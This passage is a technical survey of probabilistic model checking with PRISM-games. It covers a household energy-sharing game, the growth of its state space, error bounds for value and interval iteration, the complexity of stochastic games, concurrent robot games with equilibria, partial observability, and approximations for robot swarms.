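Chen and colleagues proposed a simple repair that allows the manager to cancel one job per step whenever the cost is above the limit. In the model, the cost is above the limit as soon as two jobs are running. The manager is a player outside the coalition, so the model checker treats it as cancelling whichever job hurts the coalition most.

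In the two-household example, the manager can cancel household 1's new job before it earns anything, so what household 1 can guarantee itself by ignoring the limit falls from 1/2 to 0. In the full model, the repair reversed the order of the coalitions: full collaboration became the best option, and small coalitions could no longer guarantee themselves a better score by deviating. The scoring can't explain this reversal, because the code for the repaired scheme scores coalitions in the same way as before, which disadvantages large ones.

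The result describes what a deviating household can guarantee itself, and a real manager might be more lenient than the one in the query. The model also lets the manager cancel any running job, even one started within the rules, and does not record who broke the limit. A working scheme would need a way to identify offenders, or honest households would bear part of the punishment.

### How the model grows from two to seven households

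Chen and colleagues stopped at seven households, explaining that the size of the model is exponential in the number of households. PRISM's web page gives these figures for a 2.8 GHz computer with 32 gigabytes of memory:

| Households | States | Growth factor | Seconds to build | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,302 | – | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 33,528 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 178,272 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 16.6 |
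| 5 | 743,904 | 4.2 | 14.5 | 69.9 |
| 6 | 2,384,369 | 3.2 | 56.9 | 232.1 |
| 7 | 6,241,312 | 2.6 | 215.0 | 749.6 |

As households are added, the factor by which each one multiplies the number of states falls from 6.3 to 2.6. Under exponential growth, this factor would stay roughly constant.

This is because, in the code, the manager contacts one household per step, so at most one job can start in each step. No job lasts longer than four steps, so at most four jobs can run at once, however many households there are. Two jobs also can't both have four steps left, because they would have had to start in the same step, so two running jobs have 15 possible combinations of remaining times instead of 16. For zero, one, two, three and four running jobs, there are 1, 4, 15, 50 and 125 combinations.

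With N households, of which k have a job running, there are C(N, k) ways to choose those k. For each choice and each combination of remaining times, the model has one state before the manager contacts anyone and N states for the household it contacts. It also has four more for each of the N − k free households, one per possible length of a new job. Once the scheme is under way, each time step therefore has

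Σ C(N, k) · pₖ · (1 + N + 4(N − k)) states, for k from 0 to 4

where pₖ is the number of combinations of remaining times. The first few steps have fewer states because not enough jobs have had time to start, and at the final moment no new jobs arrive. With these corrections, the formula gives all six published counts exactly.

For large N, the number of states given by the formula grows as the fifth power of N, which is polynomial, not exponential. Eight households would have about 14 million states, and twenty would have about 2.5 billion. If each added household multiplied the count by 2.6 instead, twenty would have well over a trillion. PRISM-games stored each state separately at the time, so 2.5 billion was still far more than it could handle, but eight households would have needed only 2.3 times as many states as seven.

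The statement about exponential growth would be right if the manager contacted every household in every step. Each household could then independently have zero to four steps left on its job, which makes 5ᴺ combinations, or 78,125 for seven households, compared with 6,469 in the actual model. The sensor model has this kind of independence, because every sensor always has its own preferred target and level of confidence. Its number of states grew by a factor of 9.4 from three sensors to four, and by 8.6 from four to five.

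### How accurate the numbers are

PRISM-games stopped value iteration when no state's value had changed by more than a tolerance ε in the last sweep. This test can end the iteration far too early, as the doorway example showed. How large the error can be depends on how slowly a run can leave a loop.

Suppose a device keeps retrying a task. In each step, it succeeds with probability 0.0005, breaks with probability 0.0005 and otherwise tries again. Success and failure are equally likely, so the probability that it ever succeeds is 1/2. Value iteration starts from 0 and, with a tolerance of one millionth, stops at 0.499 after 6,213 sweeps. The error is about 0.001, a thousand times the tolerance.

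Soleymani and Farina (2026) give the general relation in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. If each update shrinks the distance between any two sets of values by at least a fraction γ, and the last update changed no value by more than ε, the error can be as large as ε/γ. For the device, γ is 0.001, the probability of leaving the loop. Even a small model can have a tiny γ. For example, a loop that can be left only by getting thirty heads in a row needs about thirty states, and the chance of leaving is less than one in a billion per attempt. If the chance of leaving is small enough, the method stops almost at once with an answer near 0, even if the true value is 1/2 or higher.

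Chen and colleagues tested how the number of sweeps depends on the tolerance. In several of their models, each additional decimal place required about the same number of extra sweeps. This pattern doesn't show that the result is accurate to within the tolerance, because the retrying device follows it too, needing about 2,300 more sweeps for each decimal place, and its error is still a thousand times the tolerance.

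Interval iteration corrects the test by computing two sequences of values. One starts at 0 and rises, the other starts at 1 and falls, and the true value always lies between them. The method stops only when the two are close enough. For the retrying device they develop as follows:

| Sweeps | Lower bound | Upper bound | Change in last sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.3162 | 0.6838 | 0.00018 |
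| 6,213 | 0.4990 | 0.5010 | just under 0.000001 |
| 13,809 | 0.4999995 | 0.5000005 | about 0.0000000005 |

After 6,213 sweeps, the bounds are still 0.002 apart, so interval iteration continues. It needs more than twice as many sweeps as the simple test, but its answer is correct to within the stated error.

In games and MDPs, the upper bound can get stuck in a loop, as it did at the doorway when robot A moved first. The program therefore has to find sets of states in which a run can stay forever, and lower their upper bound to the value of the best exit. In an MDP, it can find these sets in advance and merge each into a single state. In a game, the opponent's choices affect which exits the coalition can use, so the program has to repeat the search as the bounds improve. Chen and colleagues remark that removing such loops in advance works for MDPs when the loops earn no reward, but doesn't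 extend efficiently to games.

The household results are still reliable, because the clock in the model only moves forward and no run can return to an earlier state before the third day ends. Each of the 48 steps takes at most three moves: the manager contacts a household, a job arrives, and the household decides. The values are therefore exact after 144 sweeps, apart from rounding. If the stopping test ended the computation earlier, fewer than 144 further changes would be missing, each of at most ε, because no update can make a larger change than the previous one. With ε set to one millionth, the error is below 0.00015.

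Interval iteration would work here without a search for loops. The reward for each move is at most 1, so 144 is a safe starting value for the upper bound, and the two bounds meet after 144 sweeps. The guarantee covers the arithmetic but not the model, which includes the scoring of coalitions.

### How hard turn-based games are to solve

The household game is easy to solve because its clock lets a program start at the last step and work backwards. Games with loops are harder. Value iteration can need exponentially many sweeps in the size of the game, and for decades nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for these games.

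Researchers did know that the answers are easy to verify. Suppose the question is whether a coalition can reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. If it can, a list giving one action for each of its states proves it. With those actions fixed, only the opponent has choices left, so the game becomes an MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the coalition can't, a fixed strategy for the opponent proves that in the same way. The problem is therefore in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs that can be checked quickly.

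Chen and colleagues proved that most of rPATL belongs to this class, provided that step limits are written in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 counts as 1,000 symbols of input. The exception is the reward query in which a run that never reaches its target earns nothing. For this query, the best action can depend on how much the player has already collected. In one example, a player earns 1 on each visit to a state and can then either stop and keep the total or continue, with a 10% risk of losing everything. The best plan that ignores the past stops with probability 1/9 on each visit and earns 2.8 on average. A player who continues eight times and stops on the ninth visit earns 3.9 on average. In general, a plan that uses the past may have to keep track of exponentially large totals, so proofs for these queries can be exponentially long.

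In 2013 the article called it a long-standing open problem whether reachability games have a polynomial-time algorithm. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published quasipolynomial algorithms for several related kinds of game, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The running time of a quasipolynomial algorithm grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. In October, Soleymani and Farina obtained a quasipolynomial algorithm for reachability games by another route. The values of a game are a fixed point of the value iteration update, meaning that the update leaves them unchanged. Soleymani and Farina found a faster way to approximate fixed points for a broad class of functions that includes these updates. They also pointed out that a polynomial-time method for this class would give a polynomial-time algorithm for the games.

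In November, OpenAI solved a famous problem about linear programming, which means optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier polynomial-time methods could need more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so its number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. This applies directly to MDPs, because the best reachability probabilities in an MDP are the solution of a linear program. With two opposing players, the maxima and minima no longer fit into a single linear program.

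Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, used a construction from the linear-programming result to solve games. Their algorithm is strongly polynomial for a fixed number k of states in which chance decides, but the exponent in its running time grows like 2ᵏ, so it is useless for a model with millions of such states. One of their intermediate results goes further for reachability games, because it approximates fixed points in polynomial time for the class of functions that Soleymani and Farina studied. Together, the two papers imply that reachability games can be solved in polynomial time, although neither draws this conclusion.

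The new method is not a practical replacement for value iteration. Lu and colleagues prove a bound on the number of queries in its central search, and this bound grows like the 60th power of the number of unknowns. A game has one unknown per state, so even ten states would give a bound of around 10⁶⁰ queries.

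## Robots that choose at the same time, and see only part of the scene

In the household game, the manager contacts one household at a time, so each state has a single decision-maker. Two robots crossing a room move at the same time, and each chooses its move without knowing the other's. The right model is a concurrent stochastic game, in which all players choose actions simultaneously in each state and their joint action determines the probability distribution of the next state. MDPs and turn-based games are special cases in which only one player has a choice at a time.

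In *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) describe how they added such games to PRISM-games. In one of their test cases, two robots have to swap corners without colliding.

### Two robots crossing a grid

The robots start in diagonally opposite corners of a square grid, and each has to reach the other's starting corner. In each step a robot picks a horizontal, vertical or diagonal move towards its goal. Obstacles can push it off course, so with probability 0.25 it moves in one of the two neighbouring directions instead. For example, a robot that tries to go north-west goes north or west with probability 0.125 each. The robots crash if they end up in the same cell.

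Suppose the robot in the south-west corner of a 3 × 3 grid tries to go north while the robot in the north-east corner tries to go south-west. They crash only if the first drifts into the central cell and the second arrives there as planned, which has probability 0.125 × 0.75, or about 0.094.

Each robot leaves its starting corner on its first move and can't return. Apart from that, any pair of positions can occur, so a grid with l cells per side has (l² − 1)² + 1 states. This formula matches all five published counts, from 226 states for l = 4 to 330,626 for l = 24. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018) checked an earlier version of the case with a disturbance of 0.1 in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, and the formula also matches those counts. A third robot moving in the same way would raise the count for l = 24 to about 190 million.

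The first query is in rPATL, the logic used for the households:

⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ P max=? [ ¬crash U goal₁ ]

The highest probability with which robot 1 can reach its goal without a crash, whatever robot 2 does, is about 0.912 on a 5 × 5 grid, 0.939 on a 10 × 10 grid and 0.958 on a 20 × 20 grid. These figures hold even if robot 2 only tries to cause a collision.

### Why a robot needs to toss a coin

The doorway is small enough to show how a model checker gets such numbers. Robot A wants the run to end safely and robot B wants to prevent it. When the robots took turns, A's chance was 0 if A moved first and 1 if B did. Now they choose at the same moment. If only one step remains, A's chance of a safe ending is as follows:

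| | B tries | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A tries | 0 | 1 |
| A waits | 1 | 0 |

Such a table is a matrix game, in which one player picks the row to get a high number and the other picks the column to get a low one. If A always tries, B can try too, and if A always waits, B can wait, so A is guaranteed nothing either way. If A tosses a fair coin to decide, its chance of success is 1/2 whatever B does. B can also hold A to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, so the value of the game is 1/2. According to the minimax theorem, every matrix game has such a value if both players may randomise.

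If both robots try with two steps left, they avoid a crash with probability 0.8 and then have one step left, which is worth 1/2, so the entry is 0.4. If both wait instead, they also have one step left, so the entry is 0.5.

| | B tries | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A tries | 0.4 | 1 |
| A waits | 1 | 0.5 |

If A tries with probability p, its chance is 0.4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p when B tries, and p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p when B waits. The first expression falls as p grows and the second rises, so A's worst-case chance is highest where they are equal, at p = 5/11. The value there is 8/11, or about 0.727. For larger tables, software solves a linear program to find the mix of rows that guarantees the largest possible value v against every column.

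Randomising also helps in bigger models. In another case, Kwiatkowska and colleagues model two investors who earn less if they cash in their shares in the same month, and a market that can temporarily bar them from investing. Over three months, if the investors decide in turn, the first can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 by investing at once. If they decide simultaneously, it can guarantee about 4.33 by investing in the first month with probability 0.49 and otherwise waiting, because the second investor can no longer be sure of choosing the same month.

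### A small game in every state

Value iteration for concurrent games repeats the doorway calculation in every state. For state s, the program builds a matrix whose entry for actions a and b is

Σ P(s, a, b, s′) · V(s′)

where V holds the values from the previous sweep. The new value of s is the value of this matrix game. The solution also gives the player's best mix of actions in s, and these mixes together form its strategy. With a step limit, the method is exact apart from rounding.

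Without a step limit, the value of the doorway game approaches 1, but no strategy of A achieves 1. If the current value is x, the next is x + (1 − x)²/(2 − 1.8x). Starting from 0, this gives 0.5, 0.727, 0.835, 0.890, 0.920 and so on. If A tries with probability 0.01 in each step, B's best reply is to try in every step. Each step then ends safely with probability 0.99 and in a crash with probability 0.002, so A's overall chance is 0.99/0.992, or about 0.998. Trying less often brings A closer to 1, but if A never tries, B can wait forever and A's chance is 0. Trying rarely is also slow. With probability 0.01, A needs 100 steps on average against a B that only waits.

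The iteration slows as it approaches 1. With a tolerance of one millionth, PRISM-games' stopping test ends the computation after about 450 sweeps, when the error is still about 0.00045. Getting within a millionth of the true value would take about 200,000 sweeps. Kwiatkowska and colleagues had not extended interval iteration to concurrent games, so their figures of 0.912, 0.939 and 0.958 are good estimates without an error bound.

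The next table gives the time in seconds that PRISM-games took to check four queries on a 2.1 GHz computer, with 16 GB of memory for the program. Robot 2 acts as an opponent in the "guarantee" columns, and each robot pursues its own goal in the "equilibrium" columns. The step limit equals the side length of the grid.

| Grid | States | Reach goal within limit, guarantee | Reach goal within limit, equilibrium | Expected steps, guarantee | Expected steps, equilibrium |
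|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 226 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 8 × 8 | 3,970 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| 12 × 12 | 20,450 | 7.3 | 12 | 25 | 230 |
| 16 × 16 | 65,026 | 41 | 57 | 104 | 3,284 |
| 24 × 24 | 330,626 | 232 | 1,740 | 802 | not reported |

On the largest grid, 24 sweeps over 330,626 states require solving up to eight million matrix games, whereas a turn-based game, such as the household scheme, needs only a maximum or minimum in each state. The number of choices matters as much as the number of states. PRISM-games handled a concurrent model of a radio protocol with 3.3 million states because each side had only one action in most states. When players had a choice of actions in almost every state, the practical limit within two hours was hundreds of thousands of states for guarantees and tens of thousands for equilibria.

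### When each robot has its own goal

Treating the other robot as an enemy is safe but pessimistic, since robot 2's goal is only to reach its own corner. Game theory uses equilibria to describe players whose goals differ but are not opposed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose that at the doorway a robot scores 2 for going first, 1 for letting the other go first, 0 if both wait and −1 if both try to go first. This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one robot tries and scores 2 while the other waits and scores 1. In the third, each robot tries with probability 1/2 and scores 1/2 on average.

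A social-welfare equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium with the highest total score. Here the first two both qualify, each with a total of 3. For costs such as time or energy, the counterpart is the social-cost equilibrium, which has the lowest total.

A correlated equilibrium adds a shared random signal, such as a traffic light that shows green to one robot and red to the other with equal probability. If both obey the light, the robot that sees green goes and scores 2, while the other waits and scores 1, so each averages 1.5. Neither gains by disobeying alone, because waiting on green scores 0 and going on red scores −1. The robots' total score is as high as in the best Nash equilibria, but they share it equally on average. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute, because their conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions.

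PRISM-games computes social-welfare and social-cost equilibria. For the two robots, the query is

⟨⟨robot 1 : robot 2⟩⟩ max=? ( P [ ¬crash U goal₁ ] + P [ ¬crash U goal₂ ] )

Value iteration now solves a game with two score tables in each state, one per robot. The resulting strategies are subgame-perfect, meaning that they form an equilibrium from every state, including states that the robots reach only if one of them deviates. On every grid from 4 × 4 upwards, both robots reach their goals with probability 1, because with unlimited time they can avoid each other.

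The robots conflict again when the step limit is tight. On a 3 × 3 grid with a limit of two steps, each robot can reach its goal in time only by taking the diagonal, so both head for the central cell. They collide there with probability 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. A robot succeeds only if it reaches the centre, the other drifts off course, and its own second move goes as planned, which has probability 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.14. On odd-sized grids with slightly more time, one robot takes the diagonal at equilibrium and the other takes a longer route. The robot on the diagonal is more likely to succeed, even though the game is symmetric.

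The method works only if each player's objective is certain to be settled eventually, whatever the players do. This holds for the grid, because a robot has to keep moving and makes progress towards its goal, but not for the doorway without a step limit, where both robots can wait forever. It is not known whether exact equilibria always exist in games without a step limit, so in general the tool looks for strategies from which no player can gain more than a small ε by deviating. In all the team's cases, no player could gain anything by deviating.

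### What happens if a player does not play its part

The probabilities of 0.939 on the 10 × 10 grid and 1 from the equilibrium are different kinds of result. The table shows what each concept gives a player and what it requires of the other players.

| Concept | What a player gets | What it requires of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee against all strategies | at least the computed value | nothing |
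| Nash equilibrium | no gain from changing its own strategy alone | all others play their equilibrium strategies |
| Social-welfare equilibrium | the same, with the highest total of any Nash equilibrium | the same, and everyone has picked the same equilibrium |
| Correlated equilibrium | no gain from ignoring its signal | all others follow their signals |

The equilibrium value no longer applies if the other robot has a fault or its designer had other goals. It also does not cover two players deviating together.

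Two cooperative robots can still fail if they follow different equilibria. When several social-welfare equilibria exist, PRISM-games picks one that gives player 1 the highest value. Suppose each robot's engineers run the tool with their own robot as player 1. At the doorway, each robot then gets "try" from the equilibrium that favours it. Both try, and each scores −1 instead of the 2 its engineers expected. To avoid this, the two teams have to agree on one equilibrium, or the robots need a shared signal.

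A social-welfare equilibrium has the highest total among the outcomes where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. That total can be much lower than the players could reach together, as in a game with three investors.

### Three or more parties

The robot queries split the players into two sides. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to any number of coalitions, each with its own objective.

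In the public good game, three players each have €10 and can put none, half or all of it into a common fund. The fund is multiplied by a factor f and divided equally. If f = 2 and everyone invests everything, each player profits by €10. This is not an equilibrium, because a player who invests only €5 while the other two invest everything profits by €11.67. In the only equilibrium, nobody invests and nobody profits.

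For f = 3, every combination of investments is an equilibrium. Each euro a player invests returns exactly one euro to that player, so its profit depends only on what the others invest. The paper lists only two of these equilibria, one where everyone invests nothing and one where everyone invests everything. The second is the social-welfare equilibrium, with a profit of €20 each, but no player has a reason to prefer investing, since it would make the same profit by keeping its money.

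When the team played the game over several months, players acting separately invested nothing when f was 2 or less. If players 2 and 3 formed a coalition, they began to invest at lower values of f, and player 1 profited from their investments. A tool that can only handle two sides would have to impose such a coalition, so it would predict cooperation among players who have no reason to cooperate.

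The second case is a protocol for sharing a secret. Three agents each hold one share, and all three shares are needed to reconstruct the secret. In each round, each agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, and should send its share to the others if it gets heads. The agents then reveal their coins. If someone should have sent a share and did not, the protocol stops. If nobody cheated but some shares are missing, the agents get new shares and start another round.

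An agent likes to learn the secret and prefers that others do not. Let u₃ be its score if all three learn the secret, u₁ if it alone does and u₀ if nobody does. An earlier mathematical analysis had shown that, with two honest partners, a selfish agent gains by cheating only if

(u₁α² + u₀(1 − α)²) / (α² + (1 − α)²) > u₃

With scores of 2, 0 and 1 for u₁, u₀ and u₃, this means α > 1/2. When α is small, the others will probably not send their shares in the same round, so a cheater is likely to end the protocol without learning anything. Model checking also showed that cheating starts at α = 0.5 for the team's chosen scores. With one honest and one unreliable partner, a case the formula doesn't cover, it showed that cheating starts at α = 0.4.

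The time needed to check the model rises steeply with the number of agents that have choices. With one selfish agent and two honest ones, the model had 4,279 states and took 0.6 seconds to check. With three selfish agents, it had four times as many states and took 170 times as long.

Most of this time goes into finding equilibria. The program goes through combinations of supports, where a player's support is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. For each combination, it looks for probabilities that make every player indifferent between the actions in its support. With two players, these conditions are linear, because a player's expected score depends on only one opponent's probabilities. With three, the conditions contain products of two opponents' probabilities, so the program needs a non-linear solver. A player with m actions has 2ᵐ − 1 possible supports, and the number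 of combinations is the product of these counts over all players. The table shows the time to solve a single one-shot game, either one about voting or one with randomly drawn scores.

| Players | Actions each | Supports | Voting game, seconds | Random scores, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 343 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 3,375 | 19 | 204 |
| 3 | 5 | 29,791 | 337 | 5,801 |
| 4 | 3 | 2,401 | 6.8 | 183 |
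| 5 | 3 | 16,807 | 253 | 5,002 |

Value iteration may have to solve such a game in every state on every sweep. The public good game, played over two months, took about 8 seconds with three players, 7 with four and 2,291 with five.

The results for three or more players also depend more on numerical software. The tool gives an exact solver 20 milliseconds to rule out each support, then passes those it cannot rule out to IPOPT, a numerical optimiser that searches for local solutions. In the random game with five players and three actions, the exact solver left 10,200 of the 16,807 supports undecided. IPOPT can fail to find an equilibrium that exists, so the tool could in principle miss the one with the highest total.

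### Robots that see only their surroundings

So far, each robot could base its choice on the whole joint state, including the other robot's exact position. A real robot may see only the cells around it. On the 24 × 24 grid, a robot that knows its own position and can see the eight neighbouring cells has at most 576 × 9 = 5,184 different observations, compared with 330,626 joint states. It must choose the same action, or the same mix of actions, in all states that give it the same observation.

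Value iteration doesn't work when a robot sees only part of the scene, because it picks the best action in each state separately. If the best actions in two states differ but the robot can't tell the states apart, it has to compromise. The right compromise depends on how often the robot will be in each state, which in turn depends on its strategy.

Memory can help a robot work out where it is from what it saw earlier. Suppose a robot must turn left at the first of two identical-looking junctions and right at the second, and a wrong turn leads to a dead end. Without memory, a robot that always turns the same way fails, and one that turns left with probability p at each junction succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. A robot with one bit of memory can record whether it has already passed a junction, so it can always succeed.

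The answer changes if the robot might start at either junction and doesn't know which. The table gives the highest success probability the robot can guarantee.

| Strategy | Start at the first junction | Start at either junction |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, deterministic | 0 | 0 |
| No memory, randomised | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One bit of memory, deterministic | 1 | 0 |
| One bit of memory, randomised | 1 | 1/2 |

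The robot gets the 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at the first junction it meets and turning right at the next. The first column shows what logicians call objective ability, where the strategy has to work only from the actual starting state. The second column shows subjective ability, where the strategy has to work from every state the players cannot distinguish from the actual one.

### What a model checker can decide

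*Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) establishes how hard it is to check what a coalition can achieve when its members have only partial observation, using two logics. Probabilistic ATL (PATL) resembles rPATL without rewards and allows one temporal operator per coalition statement, as in "the coalition can reach the goal with probability at least 0.9". PATL* allows temporal operators to be combined, as in "from some point on, the choice never changes again".

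| Logic | Strategies of the coalition | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| PATL* | perfect recall of all past observations | undecidable, even with a single agent |
| PATL | no memory, deterministic | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| PATL | no memory, randomised | in EXPTIME |
| PATL, statements about all agents together | no memory, randomised | in PSPACE |
| PATL* | no memory, deterministic | PSPACE-complete |
| PATL* | no memory, randomised | open |

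A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer for every model. A strategy with perfect recall can react differently to each of infinitely many observation histories, and there is no general limit on how much history it may need. Some models can still be solved, and limiting the number of steps leaves only finitely many histories.

A problem in EXPTIME can be solved in time at most exponential in the size of the model. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and a PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest of these. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that can be solved in polynomial time given instant answers to problems in NP. The results are the same for objective and subjective ability.

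In all the decidable cases, only the coalition is restricted to strategies without memory. Its opponents may randomise, remember everything and see the entire state. A positive answer therefore holds even against opponents that are better informed than any real robot. A negative answer may be too pessimistic, since a real opponent with poor sensors might not manage to exploit the coalition's weakness.

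If the coalition's strategies are deterministic and have no memory, there are finitely many of them, so an algorithm can in principle check them one by one. For each, it fixes the coalition's choices and solves the remaining MDP for the opponents. This does not work for randomised strategies, because there are infinitely many. Belardinelli and colleagues instead treat each probability in a strategy as an unknown real number. Equations link these numbers to the chance of success and force equal choices in states that look alike. The algorithm must then decide whether the coalition has numbers for which the chance of success meets the bound, whatever the opponents' numbers are. Known algorithms can decide such statements about real numbers in exponential time. If the coalition contains all the agents, the part about opponents disappears, which explains the better PSPACE result.

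Excluding randomisation would make the problem easier, but it can leave a coalition defenceless. Belardinelli and colleagues give the example of two rangers, each of whom guards two zones of a forest but can cover only one at a time. If the rangers follow a fixed rule, a poacher who remembers earlier attacks will find the uncovered zones. If each ranger tosses a separate fair coin to choose a zone, every zone is covered half the time and the poacher learns nothing useful from earlier attacks. In PRISM-games, by contrast, a coalition acts as a single player and may choose a random joint action, so its members may need a shared random signal to carry out the computed strategy.

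The bound is exponential in the size of the model, which already grows exponentially with the number of agents. It is roughly 2^(n log n), where n is the number of agents times the number of states times the number of actions. For two robots with three actions each on the 4 × 4 grid, n is 1,356, which gives about 2^14,000 steps. With full observation, PRISM-games checked the same grid in a fraction of a second.

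The results for strategies without memory also cover any fixed amount of memory, because the modeller can include the memory's contents in the agent's local state. The agent then chooses both its move and what to store next. If each of two robots has three bits of memory, and so eight possible contents, the model can have up to 64 times as many states. No fixed amount of memory is enough for every model, so if robots with three bits can't succeed, robots with four bits might still be able to.

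### When the model is slightly wrong

Everything above assumes that the players know the probabilities exactly. How much an error matters depends on the type of strategy.

With two steps left at the doorway, robot A tries with probability 5/11, which guarantees a safe ending with probability 0.727 if the chance of a crash when both robots try is 0.2. If that chance is actually 0.3, the same strategy guarantees only 0.705. A robot that knew the true figure would try slightly less often and guarantee 0.717. A little over half of the loss of about 0.023 therefore comes from using the wrong strategy, and the rest is unavoidable.

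If A's designers know only that the crash probability lies between 0.1 and 0.3, they can let the opponent choose it. The opponent picks 0.3, so A should try with probability 10/23, which guarantees 0.717 across the range. Robust MDPs, such as those studied by Wang and colleagues, are also solved against the worst probabilities in a given set.

Equilibria can be much more fragile. When both robots toss fair coins at the doorway, trying and waiting give each robot the same average score. If a double attempt scores −1.1 instead of −1, trying averages 0.45 and waiting averages 0.5, so a robot does better by always waiting. If both do so, neither ever goes through. The equilibria in which one robot tries and the other waits are more robust because a robot that deviates from them loses 2 points. They remain equilibria under any errors smaller than 1 in the individual scores.

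A wrong assumption about what each robot can see can cause the largest error in the result. Without a step limit, trying with probability 0.01 per step gave A a safe ending with probability 0.998. Even if every double attempt caused a crash, the probability would still be 0.99. Both figures assume that B cannot see the result of A's random choice before acting. If B has a sensor fast enough to notice A's wheels start to turn, it can copy A in every step. The robots then always try together or wait together, and the probability of a safe ending is 0.

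## Robot swarms and robot teams: replacing the joint model by a smaller one

Each extra robot on the 24 × 24 grid multiplies the number of joint states by about 575. A swarm can have hundreds of robots, so analysts need a model that doesn't require listing the joint states. If the robots are identical, analysts can just count how many are doing each activity. If the robots differ but mostly work alone, a program can analyse them one at a time and combine the results. Both methods discard information, so their answers are right only if that information doesn't affect the requirement.

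### Counting robots instead of tracking them

Foraging, in which robots leave a nest to find food and bring it back, is a standard test case for swarms. If each robot is always in one of four states (resting, searching, fetching food it has located, or returning with it), a hundred robots have 4¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

Counter abstraction records only how many robots are in each local state, for example 40 resting, 30 searching, 10 fetching and 20 returning. With 100 robots and four local states, there are C(103, 3) = 176,851 possible sets of counts. If the robots are identical and the requirement depends only on these counts, the abstraction loses nothing needed to check it, because it is the symmetry reduction for interchangeable agents. The transition probabilities follow from those of a single robot. If 30 robots are searching and each finds food with probability 0.3, the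 number that find food has a binomial distribution with mean 9, and the probability that exactly nine find food is 0.157.

The number of states grows quickly if the model needs to know more about the robots:

| What the model records about 100 robots | States |
|---|---|
| How many are in each of four activities | 176,851 |
| The same, plus the activity of one particular robot | 686,800 |
| Counts for two types of robot, 50 of each | about 549 million |
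| How many are in each of ten activities | about 4.3 trillion |
| The activity of every individual robot | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Counts for four activities and 100 grid cells | about 10¹⁰⁷ |

Adding position increases the number of states the most. With 100 possible cells, a robot has 400 local states instead of four, which gives more possible counts than there were joint states without positions. Counting models therefore usually leave position out and assume that a robot's chance of finding food or meeting another robot is the same everywhere.

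The number of transitions can also be a problem. Suppose 25 robots are in each activity, and in every step each robot either stays or moves on to the next one. The swarm can then reach 66,351 different counts in a single step, more than a third of the total. If only one robot moves at a time, it can reach at most five.

### Following the average

Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, used PRISM to study foraging swarms of 100 to 500 robots. Their robots have five activities, each lasting up to 50 time steps. An exact model of one robot would have to record its current activity and how long it has been in it, which gives 250 local states. For a hundred robots, there would then be about 3 × 10⁸⁹ possible combinations of the number of robots in each local state.

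The team avoided this by replacing random moves with averages. If 20 robots are searching and each finds food with probability 0.3, exactly six move on. Equations give the number of robots in each activity at the next step, rounded to whole robots, so the model has a single run for given parameters.

This is a form of mean-field approximation, which treats a large population as if it always behaved like its average. If xᵢ is the share of robots in state i, and pᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that a robot in state i moves to state j when the shares are x, the next share in state j is

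Σ xᵢ · pᵢⱼ(x), summed over all states i.

There is one equation per local state, however many robots there are.

A probability from the model checker has a different meaning when the model uses averages. Konur and colleagues asked how likely a swarm is to have at least its initial energy at all times after step 2,000. They let the swarm size range from 100 to 500 and the chance of finding food from 0 to 1, and PRISM returned 0.59. Nothing in the model is random once these parameters are fixed, so 0.59 must be the share of parameter settings that meet the requirement, not the chance that a particular swarm keeps its energy.

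They also verified "with probability 1" that the swarm's energy, initially 2 million units, never falls to 1.9 million. For real robots that act at random, this can't be strictly true. Each robot uses 50 units per step when searching or trying to grab food, so 500 robots that all failed to grab any food in the first four steps would use up the margin of 100,000. The chance of this is tiny, but the averaged model leaves it out.

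Rounding can cause larger errors. If ten robots each leave an activity with probability 0.04 per step, an average of 0.4 robots leave in the first step. This rounds to zero, so all ten stay forever in the rounded model. Without rounding, an average of only about 1.3 robots would remain after 50 steps.

How far a real swarm deviates from the average depends on its size. Suppose each robot is searching with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The table shows the probability that the share of searching robots differs from 1/2 by at least 0.1, and the upper bound on that probability from Hoeffding's inequality, which is 2e^(−0.02N) for N robots.

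| Robots | Typical deviation | Chance of deviating by 0.1 or more | Upper limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |

For ten robots, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative, and the average is a poor guide anyway. Konur and colleagues give no error bound for their swarm.

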